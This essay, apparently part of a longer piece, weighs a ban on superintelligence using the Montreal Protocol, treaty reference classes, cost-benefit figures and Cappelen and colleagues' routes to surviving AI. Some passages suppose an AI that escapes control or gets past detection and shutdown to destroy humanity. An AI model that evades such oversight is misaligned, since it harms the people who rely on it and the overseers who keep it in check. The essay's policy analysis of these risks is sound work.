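In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Every UN member has since joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

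#### Computing the world avoided

Atmospheric scientists estimate what the protocol achieved by running a computer model of the atmosphere twice, once with countries' actual and expected emissions and once with emissions that keep growing. They call the second run the "world avoided".

The model simulates the gases rising until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. It also simulates how losing ozone, which absorbs sunlight, cools the upper atmosphere. That cooling changes the winds and allows ozone-destroying reactions like those over Antarctica to spread.

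Paul Newman and colleagues published one of these simulations in 2009. They assumed that production of ozone-destroying gases grew by 3% a year, reaching about ten times its 1987 level by 2065. In their simulation, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes, which include most of Europe and the United States.

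Paul Young and colleagues added plants to the calculation in 2021. More ultraviolet radiation would damage plants, which would then store less carbon. They estimated that plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century, adding 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows exactly how sensitive plants are to ultraviolet radiation. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases and would have caused more warming directly.

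These counterfactuals are much better supported than any for AI. Chemists can measure the reactions in a laboratory, and modellers can check whether a simulation with real emissions reproduces the ozone levels that satellites observe. Nobody has an equivalent theory or record for superintelligence.

The weakest part of the ozone counterfactual is the assumption that CFC use would have kept growing without the treaty. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and other governments would probably have acted as the damage became obvious. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries' early cuts were largely ones they would have made anyway in their own interest. The models show convincingly what unlimited growth in CFCs would have done, but the protocol itself probably prevented less damage than that.

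#### What helped it succeed

Several conditions made the protocol easier to carry out:

- A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the world market.
- Companies could develop substitutes, and those that did so early stood to profit from a ban.
- Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as membership grew. Rich countries also paid for poorer ones to switch.
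- Governments could tighten the rules without negotiating a new treaty from the beginning. The 1987 text only required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a full phase-out, which rich countries had to complete by 1996.

The treaty's original text would not have been enough, because chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising under it. Governments succeeded by adopting a weak treaty and then repeatedly strengthening it.

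An AI ban would have some of the same advantages as the limits on CFCs. Few companies make advanced chips, and MIRI's draft would deny chips to countries that don't join. The biggest difference is that narrower AI may not provide the abilities people want from superintelligence, whereas refrigerators work about as well without CFCs. Tightening the rules later may also be too late if, as MIRI argues, people would get no second try.

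### Choosing a reference class for an AI ban

No past policy closely resembles a ban on superintelligence, so any reference class is a compromise. These are some plausible choices.

| Reference class | Record | Main difference from an AI ban |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties outside trade and finance | Mostly no measurable intended effect | Many concern how governments treat their own citizens |
| Agreements on dangerous technologies with civilian uses | Some restraint, some secret violations | Most of these technologies existed when governments restricted them |
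| Limits on conventional forces in Europe | Mixed | Tanks and troops are easier to count than algorithms |
| Weapons banned before armies deployed them | Few known violations | Governments often gave up little |
| Controls on a product with few makers | One great success, the Montreal Protocol | CFCs had good substitutes |

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compare AI with other dangerous technologies that have civilian uses. They looked for non-compliance with agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological dangers and on exports. This comparison is a sensible way to find weaknesses that an AI agreement might share, but a handful of case studies can't give a reliable success rate.

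The European class is larger, with 22 agreements since the First World War. *Conventional arms control agreements in Europe* compares them on four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether rival great powers took part. These conditions can combine in 16 ways, which leaves fewer than two agreements per combination on average. Narrowing a class makes its members more relevant but soon leaves too few for a useful count.

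Governments have banned some weapons before any army used them widely, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995. A superintelligence ban would be similar in that nobody would have to dismantle anything. But several governments and companies value advanced AI far more than armies valued blinding lasers.

The choice of reference class can matter more than the details of the proposal. Suppose three analysts agree that an AI ban has features that double its odds of success, but they start from classes with success rates of 10%, 30% and 60% (figures invented for illustration). Their final estimates are 18%, 46% and 75%. An analyst can limit bias by choosing the class before looking at its record, including every case that fits, and reporting the results for more than one class.

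The answer also depends on what counts as success. Most of the treaty studies asked whether members made measurable progress. Such progress would support a claim that a ban lowers the risk, but a claim that a ban would prevent catastrophe needs a stricter test. In 2018 scientists discovered that someone was releasing a CFC banned under the Montreal Protocol, and later measurements traced much of it to eastern China, at about 7,000 tonnes a year. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public, and the ozone layer suffered little lasting harm. If a single secret project could build a superintelligence that escapes control, a ban on building one should be compared only with agreements that no country or company ever seriously violated, which excludes even the Montreal Protocol.

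## Is a policy worth supporting if it is not enough on its own?

A policy that can't prevent an AI catastrophe on its own is still worth supporting if the benefit of reducing the risk outweighs the policy's downsides, and if it doesn't make better policies less likely. Seat belts don't prevent every road death, and few people would repeal seat-belt laws for that reason. A policy can also be enough on its own and still not be worth supporting. Hardly anyone would want a permanent worldwide ban on computers, even though it would certainly prevent superintelligence if everyone obeyed it.

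### What a small reduction is worth

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule justifies its cost. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies that figure to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, it could justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. The calculation counts only people alive today. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

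The same arithmetic shows how little a policy has to achieve to be worth its cost.

| Cost of the policy for ten years | Total per American | Risk of death it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP a year | $850 | 0.0085 percentage points |
| 1% of GDP a year | $8,500 | 0.085 points |
| 5% of GDP a year | $42,500 | 0.425 points |

A policy that cost 1% of GDP a year and cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9% would pass this test, even though 99% of the risk would remain.

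It is hard to know how much risk a policy removes. In the main version of Jones's model, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the best level falls to 7.2%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was low or the spending barely reduced it.

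These recommendations look too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and reduce risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to count ten years of spending as one. Under the same assumptions, the best budget in the simple calculation is zero, because spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person for a risk reduction worth $25,000. This problem doesn't affect the $100,000 figure, but a large budget would then be justified only if spending worked much better than Jones assumed. A cheap rule that works moderately well would still easily be worth its cost.

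Governments act as if they valued lives less than this when the danger is extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at American spending on defence against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. With a generous estimate of $3 billion in spending and a rough guess that it halved the risk, the implied value of an American life is about $0.75 million, a tenth of the benchmark Chevalier takes from Jones. This may be because people care less about extinction than about the same number of individual deaths, or because they find very small probabilities hard to judge. Asteroid budgets show what governments have been willing to pay, which may be far less than they should.

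Chevalier also points out that other countries could benefit from American safety research without paying for it. Worse, if the United States restrained its own AI companies, some countries might respond by taking more risks. The table above should therefore use the reduction that remains after other countries react.

Jones treats safety spending as separate from the speed of AI development. Lashkari questions this in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, because most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how AI develops. A ban certainly does, and its main downside is the loss of the benefits that the unbuilt AI would have brought, rather than the money spent on inspectors' salaries.

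### What delay and prohibition cost

Those benefits could include much longer lives. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

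This argument compares launching now with never launching, so it is an argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a short delay. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence could stop all those deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For someone who thinks the risk is 20% and that a year of research would cut it by a tenth, the delay would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points and so be easily worthwhile.

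Bostrom cautions that his paper leaves out other important factors and considers only the interests of people who already exist. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he replied in *full speed ahead*, is one of those people, but he finds arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

AI's customers also lose some value in a slowdown. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI on its usual schedule while spare computing power still goes to safety. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet its limits on danger and delay, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of it in the first two. If safety research is as productive as in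 the main scenario, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of initial research, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value. The scenario doesn't include the harms from surveillance and concentrated power that a worldwide halt might bring.

### Is a ban the only way?

Philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four main ways that humanity could survive AI:

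- Extremely powerful AI turns out to be too difficult to build.
- Humanity bans the research that would produce it.
- Someone builds it, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- Some systems do have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect them and shut them down.

A ban is the only way to survive if the other three have no chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues see serious obstacles to all four, but they don't say that the other three have no chance. A ban would need governments to agree that the danger is real, give up valuable technology and trust their rivals to do the same.

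They also mean a ban that protects humanity for thousands of years. A ban that lasted twenty years would not be enough, but it could help indirectly by giving researchers more time to work on AI's goals and on methods of detection.

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity by multiplying the chances that each way of surviving fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Their definition of destruction includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The table gives three of their illustrative sets of numbers.

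| Chance of success, if the routes above it fail | Even odds | Hopeful about AI's goals | Hopeful about a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical barriers | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| A ban | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Harmless goals | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Detection and shutdown | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** |

The estimated risk depends heavily on the chance assigned to each route. If every route has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%, but at 90% each, it is 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimistic estimate unreasonable and think the risk is significant, "for example at least 5%". Someone who gives the first two routes a combined 80% chance must give the other two a combined chance of at least 75% to get the risk down to 5%.

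Even the person in the last column can't truthfully call a ban the only way to avoid a catastrophe. If a ban were impossible, the risk would be 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 68%, which leaves a 32% chance of survival. But that person has strong reasons to campaign for a ban, since raising the chance of a lasting one from 30% to 40% would lower the risk by about 7 percentage points. For the person who is hopeful about AI's goals, the same increase would lower the risk by 2.7 points, while raising the chance of harmless goals from 50% to 60% would lower it by 4.3.

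Having several routes is valuable because none of them has to be very reliable. Four routes that each have an even chance of working leave the same risk as a single route that works about 94% of the time. This advantage shrinks if one problem can defeat several routes. For instance, a fierce race between companies could prevent a ban and also leave less time for safety research, so someone who assumes a ban has failed should probably lower their estimates for the later routes. Yudkowsky's warning about multiplying many stages also applies here, because an analyst can make almost any danger look small by listing more ways to survive and giving each a moderate chance.

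The routes can also work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest that researchers who hope for a ban should prepare to use accidents, or near-accidents, to win support for one.

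### Can a partial measure make things worse?

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, a related paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, turns this worry into a general argument against safety measures. In its example, a rock climber who is certain to fall has climbed four feet and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it could turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident.

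The version of the argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will have a serious safety failure, which the authors define as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do things they expect to make the world worse.

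If all four premises are true, people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this partly as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion seems absurd. They don't apply the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety may improve faster than the danger grows. The paper argues in response that every safety measure depends on fallible people or devices, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. It adds that danger would sometimes get ahead even if the two were evenly matched. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will stay safe for centuries, but they don't make failure certain.

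Rejecting certainty doesn't fully answer the argument, though. Suppose that without a given policy, AI will fail early and kill 10,000 people, after which governments will stop its development. With the policy, there is a 90% chance that AI never fails and a 10% chance that it fails later and kills a million people. The policy raises the expected number of deaths from 10,000 to 100,000, even though it will probably work.

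The weakest part of that example is the assumption that governments would stop after the early failure. *AI Survival Stories* considers a similar objection, about a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village means the first successful attack is a bigger one, but saving it is obviously right if the other attacks will happen anyway. The paper replies that an early disaster might make a later one less likely. It might, but the record is mixed. The paper mentions that nuclear accidents made it harder to build reactors, but also that air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and cars more than a million, without comparable bans.

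Other critics would reject the second premise and plan to limit the damage when AI fails. The authors doubt that this would work against a very powerful system, but they concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage from them. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and slow her fall, so they might be worth providing.

The argument applies better to some partial policies than to others. A limit on training or a slowdown in chip production keeps AI weaker, so the third premise is false for these measures while they last. The premise is more plausible for a safety test that reassures the public and lets companies build stronger systems. Someone who wants a ban could therefore use the argument against a lax licensing scheme, but not against a cap on computing power whose only flaw is that it is too high.

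### Do strong claims help a campaign?

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI explained why it preferred a single strong demand. It worried that ordinary political bargaining would weaken any law into an ineffective compromise, and it thought legislators would pass a strong enough law only if they understood the full danger. On this view, a campaign that asks for less will get a useless law.

Some evidence from climate policy supports part of this. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Fordham University published six experiments on whether a small fix reduces support for a large one. The large policy was usually a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and the small one was a nudge that enrolled households in a renewable-energy plan unless they opted out.

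| Participants | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | With the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people recruited online | 70% | 55% |
| 802 people, with the tax's costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| 1,208 people, half asked about climate | 61% | 43% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

In the first two rows, the researchers varied whether participants could choose the nudge as well as the tax. In the last two, they varied which policy people considered first. In a fifth experiment, with 800 people, the falls were smaller, at about 8 points, and could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, a nudge about retirement savings had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies. They seem to have treated the green nudge as a substitute for the tax, and on average they rated it at least as effective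 as the tax.

These results are stronger evidence against making weak demands than for making only one demand. When people considered the tax first, 87% still supported the nudge, about the same as when they considered the nudge first. If AI policy works the same way, a campaign that asks for a ban first and licensing second might lose little support for licensing, while the opposite order could greatly reduce support for the ban.

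The last experiment, with 757 people, suggests that telling people how little the nudge would achieve can solve the problem. Support for the tax was 70% when it came first and 60% when the nudge came first. With the explanation, support for the tax rose to 72%, and support for the nudge barely changed. Emily Ho, one of the researchers, told Carnegie Mellon University that setting realistic expectations would let governments use nudges without undermining more effective policies.

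A campaign could therefore support a modest AI law without weakening the case for a ban, provided it said how modest the law was. By the same reasoning, voters who believe a campaign's promise that a ban would be enough may see little need for safety research or emergency plans, just as participants in the climate experiments saw less need for a tax once they had a nudge. Those experiments didn't test whether this happens with an AI ban, and they measured answers to hypothetical choices rather than votes.

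Campaigners may also fear that they will lose the public's trust if they admit uncertainty. They might, but they might also lose it by making a confident promise that later fails. If a company evaded a ban, a campaigner who had said the ban would probably cut the risk by several percentage points would find it much easier to admit the violation and still defend the policy than one who had said the ban would prevent extinction.

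Alarming messages might also make people more worried about AI without persuading them to support a ban.

An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether strong promises win more support. Researchers could tell one random group that a ban "would prevent" extinction and another that it "would substantially reduce the risk", then ask both groups whether they support the ban, other safety laws and the campaign itself. With about 1,600 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in support. Participants could then read that a company had evaded the ban and answer more questions, to test whether the campaign loses more trust among those who heard the stronger promise.
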